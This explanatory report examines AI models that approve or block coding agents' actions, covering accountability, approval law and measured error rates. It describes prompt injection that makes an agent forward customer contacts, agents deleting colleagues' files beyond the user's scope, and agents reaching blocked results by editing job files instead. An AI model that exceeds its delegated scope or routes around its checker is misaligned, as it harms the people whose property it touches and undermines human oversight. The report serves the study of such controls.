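# Accountability when an AI model decides what is authorized: reproducibility, audit records and liability

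## What is an authorization decision, and where do AI models now make it?

An authorization decision determines whether a given actor may perform a given action on a given object. A file server makes one when an account tries to open a folder, and a finance department makes one when a clerk asks to release a payment. For most of the history of computing, these decisions came either from a rule written in advance or from a person who reviewed the request. During 2026, AI models began to make them too, most visibly in coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by running commands and changing files on a programmer's machine.

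### Identity, permission and intent

Authentication establishes who is making a request, using a password, key card or digital token to tie it to a person or program. Authorization establishes what that person or program may do. In their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. Access control refers to the models and mechanisms that express and enforce authorization. Some grant permissions by role, others by attributes of the user and the object, and others by relationships such as ownership.

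Engineers also separate the point that decides from the point that enforces. In an office with key cards, a database looks up the card number and returns yes or no, and an electric bolt then holds or releases the door. The database is the decision point and the bolt is the enforcement point, and an organisation can replace one and keep the other. In coding agents, the program that runs the agent's commands is still the enforcement point. It holds certain commands back until it receives a decision, but an AI model can now make that decision.

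That source can be a written rule, which sets conditions in advance for the facts of a request to meet. A policy engine is software that applies such rules. It always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, but it has no rule to apply in cases nobody wrote one for. A human approver can handle unforeseen cases by drawing on knowledge of the project and the people in it, and by asking what a vague request means. An AI checker is a model that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of the human approver. It works from instructions in ordinary language and can also return a verdict on cases that no rule covers.

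AI checkers also try to judge whether an action matches what the user asked for or meant to permit, which access rules mostly don't address. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, an article by Auth0, a company that sells authorization software, argues for this kind of intent check. In its example, a scheduling agent can reach a calendar, a chat service and a customer database. A user asks for a meeting with the design team, text planted by an attacker adds an order to forward all customer contacts to an outside address, and the agent does both. The agent had permission for every step, but the user wanted only the meeting. Auth0 concedes that nobody has solved the problem of inferring what a user meant to authorize from what the user says.

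Surapani and colleagues regard language models as unreliable judges of authority, and would let a model's output inform an authorization decision but not determine it. Using a separate AI checker only partly addresses their objection. The agent no longer approves its own proposals, but the checker is also a language model.

### The colleague's files

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the AI checkers of three coding agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one case, an intent check failed without any attacker. A user asked an agent to delete stale experiment artifacts, the leftover output of old test runs, for a range of work tickets, but did not say whose artifacts. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's artifacts, and the checker approved. When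 the researchers added the ownership limit to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

Suppose the same thing happens in an ordinary office. An employee tells an agent to delete the stale files from a range of old tickets. The files are in a shared folder where the employee's account can delete anything. The employee means only their own files but does not say so. The agent finds old files under those tickets, including some of a colleague's, and proposes one command to delete them all. The AI checker compares the command with the request to delete stale files, finds that they match, and allows it. The colleague still needed the files, no backup exists, and several weeks of test runs have to be repeated.

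The conventional security worked. The system knew who the employee was, and the folder's own rules allowed the deletion. The problem was the permission's scope, the set of actions and objects it covers. The employee meant "only mine", and office custom perhaps implied it, but neither the request nor the folder's settings said so. Similarly, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded in their experiment broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Their benchmark leaves scope ambiguous on purpose, so that proportion doesn't measure how often real requests have such a gap. It does show where the difficulty lies, since a checker cannot apply a limit that is absent from everything it reads.

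The case also raises the question of whether the employee had any right to permit the deletion of the colleague's files. An intent check tests only whether the employee meant to delete them, so a clear instruction to do so would pass the check even if the employee had no right to give it. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the user from the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, whose policy may forbid what a user requests.

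### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic has documented the design in unusual detail in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (25 March 2026) and in the product's current manual.

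Many actions never reach the checker. Written rules apply first. A rule can deny a command outright, force a prompt to the user, or allow something narrow such as running the project's tests. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the review. Next, read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory mostly go ahead without a check. The engineering post justifies exempting these edits by noting that the user can review them later through version control, the stored history of a software project. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. By default, though, a recognised command to delete something like the whole home directory bypasses the checker. In the terminal, Claude Code asks the user about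 the command and denies it if no answer comes within two minutes. In the office case, the agent would list the folder without a check, but its delete command would go to the checker.

The check then has two stages. In the first, the checker produces a single token (the smallest unit of a model's output), either yes to block or no to allow, and its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking. If it answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, the checker moves to the second stage, where it receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons in writing before it decides. This stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first one flagged. Most actions clear the first stage, which saves money and time but leaves most of the checker's approvals with no written reasoning.

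Both stages work from a fixed template with three slots that users and organisations can fill: which surroundings to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to make. The checker goes through the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. The default block list in Anthropic's manual includes the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which covers the colleague's files. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but has to name both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch.

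Under the written rules, then, a loose request to delete stale files should not authorise deleting a colleague's work. The engineering post explains how such approvals still happen. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to more than the words covered. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the template but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

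Claude Code removes the agent's own prose from what the checker receives, so that the agent cannot argue the checker into an approval with a line such as "the user implicitly agreed to this earlier". It also removes tool results, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the checker contain the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's standing instruction file. Before some destructive commands, Claude Code adds a note on whether unsaved work is present. These removals protect the checker but also deprive it of background. Anthropic gives the example of a job number that the user never mentioned. The checker cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the office case, if the owners' names appear only in the folder listing, Claude Code removes them too.

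The agent normally keeps working after an action is blocked. It receives a reason, in most sessions just the name of the rule that matched, and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. Users cannot change these thresholds. In runs with no user present, the March design ended the process at that point, but in the current version the action does not run and the agent continues. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Because these safeguards respond only to blocks and missing verdicts, a mistaken approval triggers none of them, and the employee in the office case would never see a prompt.

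Other coding agents give their checkers different information. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews only requests to act outside it. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its tool calls and their outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does, so it could find out who owns the files. But if the shared folder is inside the area where Codex may write, the deletion needs no approval and is never reviewed. Qwen Code has a two-stage checker much like Anthropic's. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the checker receives the user's text and the agent's tool calls but no tool results. For a file edit, it sees only the first 80 characters of the old and new text, and for a third-party tool, it sees only the tool's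 name by default. More information alone would not have saved the colleague's files because, as Yang and colleagues observe, knowing that a file belongs to someone else rules it out only if the request limits the task to the user's own files.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said that in this mode "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". In a 24 March blog entry also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quoted the documentation at the time, which said that a checker decides whether an action "matches what you asked for". In early June, Anthropic (2026) made the mode available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to users who switched it on.

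The larger step came in the summer, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Hall (2026) reported the change on the day in *PSA*. Anthropic's main argument was that people approve nearly every prompt, many apparently by reflex. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on the same plans, which takes AI approval beyond programming tools.

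By November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan and with every cloud provider, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. According to the Anthropic manual, organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode, as do unattended runs for which nobody has set a mode. Administrators can also disable auto mode. The manual warns users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

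OpenAI has been more cautious with its default. According to Codex documentation from May 2026, OpenAI sends approval prompts to the user unless someone selects the AI reviewer. Within the company, however, most usage of the Codex desktop app in April already came from sessions with AI review. AI models can also give approval later in software work, when a change enters the shared code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check on pull requests that follows a policy file. The file can set how many people must approve a change to a given part of the code and where Claude may approve.

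### Accountability and auditability

When an approved action does damage, people want to know what happened and who has to answer for it. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and judge its decisions. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which someone must explain a decision to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Soldani (2026) treats the two separately in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a practitioner's guide. Claude Code can export its permission decisions to an outside monitoring system, and according to Soldani, an organisation that turns this on can answer an auditor. The guide leaves it to the organisation's leadership to settle who is accountable when an agent acts.

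Either can exist without the other. In the office case, the employer might hold a complete record of the decision, including the request, command, verdict and model version, and still find nobody who accepts the decision as theirs. The employee never meant the request to cover the colleague's files, the manager never saw the command, and Anthropic had warned in its manual against relying on the checker for sensitive work. Conversely, a manager may accept full responsibility for whatever the department's agents do but have no way to find out why the files were lost. Surapani and colleagues ask for both by requiring that every consequential action be traceable to a human being, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards.

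A door lock makes an authorization decision by testing whether the key fits. Someone decided beforehand who should have a key, so if the wrong person gets in, the inquiry turns to whoever handed it out. An AI checker has to infer what a person meant from a few sentences that the person typed with something else in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's checker as giving up determinism for expressivity. The checker can weigh circumstances that no rule mentions, but nobody can work out its verdict in advance from a written text.

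The basis for the checker's decision can also change during a session. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes, the checker treats that as a reason to block, but Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The checker rereads it from the transcript at every check. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it can remove the message that contained the instruction.

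If a written rule had decided the request, the inquiry into the colleague's files would lead to whoever drafted the rule. A human approver could say what they took the request to mean. But if the approval came from the first stage of auto mode, the checker output only one token, so any account of how it interpreted "stale files" has to come from another source.

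## Why does a human approval carry legal and institutional weight?

If the employee's manager, rather than the AI checker, had approved the command that deleted the colleague's files, the manager might have read the request just as carelessly. But the employer could ask the manager to explain the approval, and could discipline or dismiss them if the explanation was poor. The manager's post also carried some authority over the folder, and a senior enough manager might have been entitled to accept, on the employer's behalf, the risk that a clean-up would destroy something useful. An AI checker has no post and nothing to lose, so for its verdict to carry the same weight, some person or organisation has to take responsibility for it.

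### The actor and the forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge it. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a way to find out whether EU bodies were accountable to anyone, and found the everyday use of the term "accountability" too vague for that.

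An actor can be a person or an organisation. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor the job. In the office case, the manager would answer first to the employer. If the colleague sued, a court would become a second forum, with its own questions and standards.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Bovens includes this possibility in his definition because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", since an ombudsman may get a wrong put right without having the power to punish anyone. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain a failure on television. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish information that no particular forum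 examines.

An AI checker can produce a justification and respond to questions about it. The employer can also switch it off or replace it, but the consequences fall on the people who use or sell it. A checker's verdict can still fall within an accountability relationship if an organisation has to answer for it, because Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor.

An approval's weight depends on the approver's authority as well as their accountability. A passer-by who approved a payment could be held accountable for it, but the payment would still be unauthorised. Approval rules therefore also specify who may approve.

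### What approval rules ask of the approver

Before an American federal agency puts an information system into operation, a senior official, called the authorizing official, must decide whether the risk of running it is acceptable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the procedure in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. NIST also calls the result an authorization decision, but it concerns a whole system rather than one action. The official reviews a package of evidence on security and privacy, consults colleagues, and permits or refuses operation. A permission comes with conditions and usually with an expiry date or a schedule for review.

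An authorizing official can leave nearly all the preparatory work to other staff and appoint a representative to run the process from day to day. But the representative cannot make or sign the authorization decision, because signing it accepts the risk, and NIST does not let the official delegate that. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the operations that depend on it, so they can understand the consequences of a failure. In federal agencies, only government personnel can hold the role.

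The framework allows software to assemble the evidence and, for a system under continuous monitoring, to convey the terms of what NIST calls an "automated authorization decision". The authorizing official remains responsible for understanding and accepting the risk. An agency that followed these rules could let a model approve an agent's deletions without a person approving each one, as long as an authorizing official accepted the risk of running that system. The official's signature would then cover the model's approvals as a whole, and it would matter what the official knew about the model's errors when signing.

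Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard. Under requirement 7.2.3, authorized personnel must approve each user's privileges. WithPCI's *7.2.3 Required privileges are approved by authorized personnel* reproduces the requirement from version 4.0.1, along with the steps an assessor follows. The assessor compares the privileges of a set of user accounts with the documented approvals, checking that each privilege has an approval on file, that someone authorized to approve it did so, and that it matches the user's role. The steps don't include asking how carefully the approver considered the request.

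Another rule reproduced by WithPCI covers accounts that belong to software. Since 31 March 2025, management has had to verify periodically that these accounts' privileges are still correct. The rule would presumably apply to an agent with its own account. Companies can also automate part of the process. Microsoft's guidance on the standard describes approval workflows for requirement 7.2.3 and software that grants access according to a person's job classification, though someone in the company has still chosen what access each job brings.

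All of this concerns what an account can do. In the office case, the employee's account already had permission to delete anything in the shared folder. If someone with authority had approved that permission, an assessor would find nothing wrong, although nobody had considered whether the employee should delete a colleague's work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stricter rules on who is behind an approval. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually cited as 21 CFR Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers electronic signatures on records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep or submit. Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company must verify first, and the company may never reassign it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or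 authorship. A signature that uses a password instead of a fingerprint or other biometric needs at least two components, and the company must manage it so that misusing it would take at least two people.

Companies must also adopt written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their signatures, in order to deter falsification. Other controls are meant to make it hard for a signer to disown a record later. An AI checker could not sign in this sense, because the FDA defines an electronic signature as the binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. But other FDA rules determine which steps in a company's work need a signature, and where they require none, Part 11 would not prevent software from approving the step.

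NIST, the card industry and the FDA don't require an approver who would decide the same way twice. The card industry and the FDA also ask for little explanation at the time of approval. A documented approval satisfies the card industry's assessor, and a name, a time and the stated meaning of the signature satisfy the FDA's Part 11. But if something goes wrong, an investigator can identify the person who had the authority to approve and ask them for a fuller explanation.

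### Automated decisions in European and British law

European data protection law restricts some decisions because no person made them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

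The leading case on what counts as such a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

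The court disagreed. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its reasoning that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could get around Article 22 and people would lose its protection. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article therefore applies even if the individual never invokes it.

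The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process. If that person nearly always follows the machine's output, the output may count as the decision. The ruling has limited reach for AI checkers, because many actions they review, such as deleting old test files, are not ordinarily decisions about a person, even when they harm a colleague. Article 22 becomes relevant if an agent proposes to reject a job applicant or close a customer's account and an AI checker approves it.

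The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

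The Act also relaxed the old restriction. Organisations may now take most kinds of significant decision by machine, but tighter conditions still apply when they use sensitive data such as health records. They have to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. This moves the emphasis from who took the decision to who will answer a complaint about it afterwards.

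### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Public authorities face an additional problem because legislation often gives a power to a named official, and a court may have to decide whether that official ever used it. The Federal Court of Australia faced this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), although the technology involved was only a letter template.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 821,000 dollars in tax and 335,000 dollars in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it without the officer having read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars, described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid the full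 sum on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

Two of the three judges found for the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich that the natural reading of the letter was that payment would settle the whole debt. But in their view, an officer could decide to cancel the interest only by thinking about the matter, reaching a conclusion and then expressing it. The letter could count as the expression, but the officer had never reached a conclusion on the interest and mistakenly believed that a more senior person had to approve such a large amount. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on official letters, but considered the circumstances unusual and unlikely to recur often.

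Justice Kerr dissented. Kerr thought it was enough that an officer with the authority to decide had sent a letter that looked like a decision, in the ordinary course of the job, and that Pintarich had been given no reason to doubt it. Kerr saw no difference between this and an officer dictating a letter, getting back a wrong version and signing it without checking. If an authority could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately meant, the public could not rely on anything it sent. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static".

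The majority's view stands. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal that October because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). But the case does not establish that Australian law requires a human mind behind every decision. Both sides had accepted that only a decision could cancel the interest, and the majority acknowledged that its general description of decision-making might not fit every issue.

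Parliament can also remove the difficulty by legislation. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own. The country's Migration Act 1958 similarly treats certain decisions made by a computer program as the minister's. Statutes of this kind attribute the output to an office even if no person considered the case, so that there is someone against whom a challenge can be brought.

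Pintarich also suggests that a person's presence is not sufficient for a decision. The officer started the process and had full authority to cancel the interest, but the majority found no decision on it because he had not considered the question. An official who clicks "approve" on an agent's proposal without reading it might also have made no decision. On Kerr's approach, the click would bind the authority as long as it looked like a decision to outsiders.

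### Is reproducibility what the model lacks?

A model's approval carries less weight than a human's, possibly because nobody can be sure of getting the same verdict again. If an investigator reruns the checker on the command that deleted the colleague's files, the checker may block it. An approval that might have gone the other way seems a poor basis for holding anyone responsible.

Human approvals cannot be reproduced either, because nobody can return a manager to the same afternoon, with the same workload and no knowledge of what happened next. At the trial in Pintarich's case, the tax officer had no independent recollection of his conversation with Pintarich and could not explain how the sentence about interest had come to be in the letter. The court nevertheless reached firm findings about what he had and had not decided, without anyone suggesting that he repeat the decision. It had a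 note he had made at the time, his later emails, and his answers under questioning.

A policy engine, by contrast, always gives the same verdict on the same request. This makes its verdicts easier to investigate but doesn't settle who should answer for them. Nobody treats the engine as accountable for a bad rule. The employer would look for whoever wrote the rule or decided to apply it.

People's ability to explain their decisions does not fully explain why their approvals carry weight, because even sincere explanations can be wrong. In a well-known review of experiments, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for a reason. A manager who explains an approval weeks later may likewise be constructing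 a plausible story, which a model can also do, and more fluently.

When a manager explains an approval, colleagues can contradict the explanation, an old email can disprove it, and the manager can be fired for lying. If someone asks an AI checker weeks later why it allowed a deletion, it has no memory of the check, so it generates a new explanation, and it has nothing to lose if that explanation is false. This supports the view that answerability, backed by possible consequences, describes what the model lacks better than consistency does. The approval rules fit this view, since they have detailed requirements for identifying the approver but never test whether the approver is consistent.

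Reproducibility can still help investigators find out why an approval went wrong. They can rerun a checker with one fact changed, as Yang and colleagues did when they added the ownership limit to the request and saw the verdict change. They can only ask a manager how such a change would have affected the decision, so a checker that behaves consistently may be a better subject than a person. But investigators still have to take the result to someone who can be made to act on it.

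### Approval without a person, and a person without control

Card payments show that an approval can carry full commercial weight without any human review. When a shopper taps a card, the bank that issued it normally approves or declines the payment by computer within seconds. The shop hands over the goods because the card network's rules commit the bank to honour the payments its system approves, subject to the rules on fraud and disputes. The bank has accepted responsibility for its system's decisions in advance. It can do this because it sets the limits, holds the funds, and can estimate from experience what the errors will cost.

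An employer could similarly declare that it will treat any action an AI checker approves in a given folder as its own, name the manager who accepted that risk, and promise to cover a colleague's losses. The employer would then be the actor in Bovens's sense. Its staff would know where to complain, though its liability to outsiders would depend on other rules. Few of the conditions that make this workable for banks exist by default in a coding agent. The user may not have chosen the checker deliberately, and the losses are harder to price than a card payment.

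Some processes include a person who has little control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations that built it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators, but a control-room indicator had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

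An approval prompt can put an employee in the same position. If the prompt shows a deletion command with forty file paths and no owners' names, the employee can approve it, and the employer can record who did, but the employee has little means of judging it. In their 2018 guidance on Article 22, European data protection authorities said that the person reviewing an automated decision should have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the employee would need to see whose files were on the list and have enough time to read it.

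## How often do human approvers and AI checkers get it wrong?

An approver can mistakenly allow an action it should have blocked, as the checker did with the colleague's files, or block an action the user had permitted. The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions the approver allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks. Judging an approver requires both rates, since a checker that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

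In the main tests of coding agents, AI checkers missed between about 6% and 93% of forbidden actions, and much of that spread comes from how researchers chose which actions to count as forbidden. Some researchers plant a command that almost anyone would recognise as dangerous. Others write an answer key listing the objects an agent may touch, and the key can include limits the user never mentioned.

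### Approval fatigue

People who answer the same kind of prompt dozens of times a day tend to stop reading it, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, though people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

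According to the August announcement, 62% of users had stopped answering at least some prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they reviewed seven types of agent action before approving them, including destructive commands and the reading of secret files. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

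Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who were not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, reported looking more closely at several of the riskier action types. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. The findings also concern attention rather than error, since an approval given without reading may still be correct.

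*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could miss the danger. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out approvals that did no harm.

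### Anthropic's March tests

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's checker on three sets of actions when it introduced the feature. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Claude Code had proposed during Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

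The 17% figure is the most relevant to the office case and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also reported the checker's error rates with and without its second stage. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary work. Adding the second stage reduced the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The first stage had therefore flagged more than half of the missed overeager actions, and the second stage then released them.

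That fits the pattern described earlier, in which the checker recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. It read vague instructions too broadly and sometimes treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering a new one. In the office case, the employee did ask for deletion. A checker that reasons about consent can find that request and stop checking before it establishes whose files the employee meant.

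Anthropic also tested a version of the checker that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, so it had no evidence of consent. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The checker needs the user's messages to be usable, even though it can misread them.

Anthropic conceded in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In its next study, Anthropic examined how many people review that carefully.

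### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

The study that Anthropic published in August 2026 used 1,053 paid professional testers supplied by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

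The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the checker allowed. Those counts imply that both approved the remaining 110. Blocking the commands that testers refused, as well as those the checker blocked, would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell as they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every approval of a dangerous command was a mistake.

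The study has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and released the results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read each prompt than an employee with a real shared folder. Because the software swapped the prompt, the dangerous command had no connection to the work in progress, which probably made it easier for a checker to catch than a deletion that almost fits the request. The announcement doesn't include a false-block rate for either the testers or the checker in this test.

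Anthropic's comparison of real sessions gave a similar result but is weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in the kind of work they involved.

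### Limits that nobody wrote down

The planted commands were obviously dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, instead tested auto mode on ordinary commands that become wrong because of whose property they affect. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches (separate lines of work in a software project). The requests varied in how vague they were, how many objects they might cover and how much was at stake. For each request, an answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to touch, based on the ticket, the owner and the part of the system involved.

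Claude Code proposed 253 actions that would change something, including 142 that the answer key did not permit. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through. Some got through because edits to project files skip the checker. When the usual command was unavailable, Claude Code often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. Among the 160 actions the checker did judge, it allowed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

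The checker was more likely to stop a command that covered many objects than one that removed a single, precisely named object belonging to someone else. Ji and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to how broad a command was, not checking whether each target was permitted, though differences between the tasks explain part of the pattern. They also warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidental overreach in real work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden objects next to each other. The study used one agent model in simulated environments and ran each request once. A second AI model labelled the actions and agreed with a human in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

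In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and labelled the actions directly from the answer key. They added 244 banking and workplace-chat cases containing planted instructions, making 1,116 runs in total, and recorded every action that reached a checker and the checker's verdict. On the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of the authorised actions, respectively.

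These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed. But none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so a block on this benchmark was poor evidence that the agent had exceeded its authorisation. Claude Code's checker, for example, blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones.

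A checker can catch 89% of one set of forbidden actions and miss most of another because the two tests measure different abilities. Reading a command is nearly enough to judge one that wipes a disk, which is dangerous whoever asked for it, but deleting an old test file is unremarkable unless the file belongs to someone else and the user meant only their own. In the November study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions were of this second kind and broke rules that nobody had given the checkers.

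Those approvals may not have been the checker's errors, since a human approver with the same few lines of text might also have approved them. But the colleague's files were deleted either way, and under Anthropic's written rules the checker could have blocked the deletion without knowing who owned them.

### Writing the scope down

If missing rules caused most of the misses, a better model should not help much, but supplying the rules should. Yang and colleagues tested this by resubmitting the recorded actions to the checkers, changing one condition at a time, without carrying out the actions.

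Each checker's model was first replaced with a stronger one from the same company. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and barely changed for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. These refusals also raised false blocks on authorised actions from the banking and chat cases from 23 to 134 of 224.

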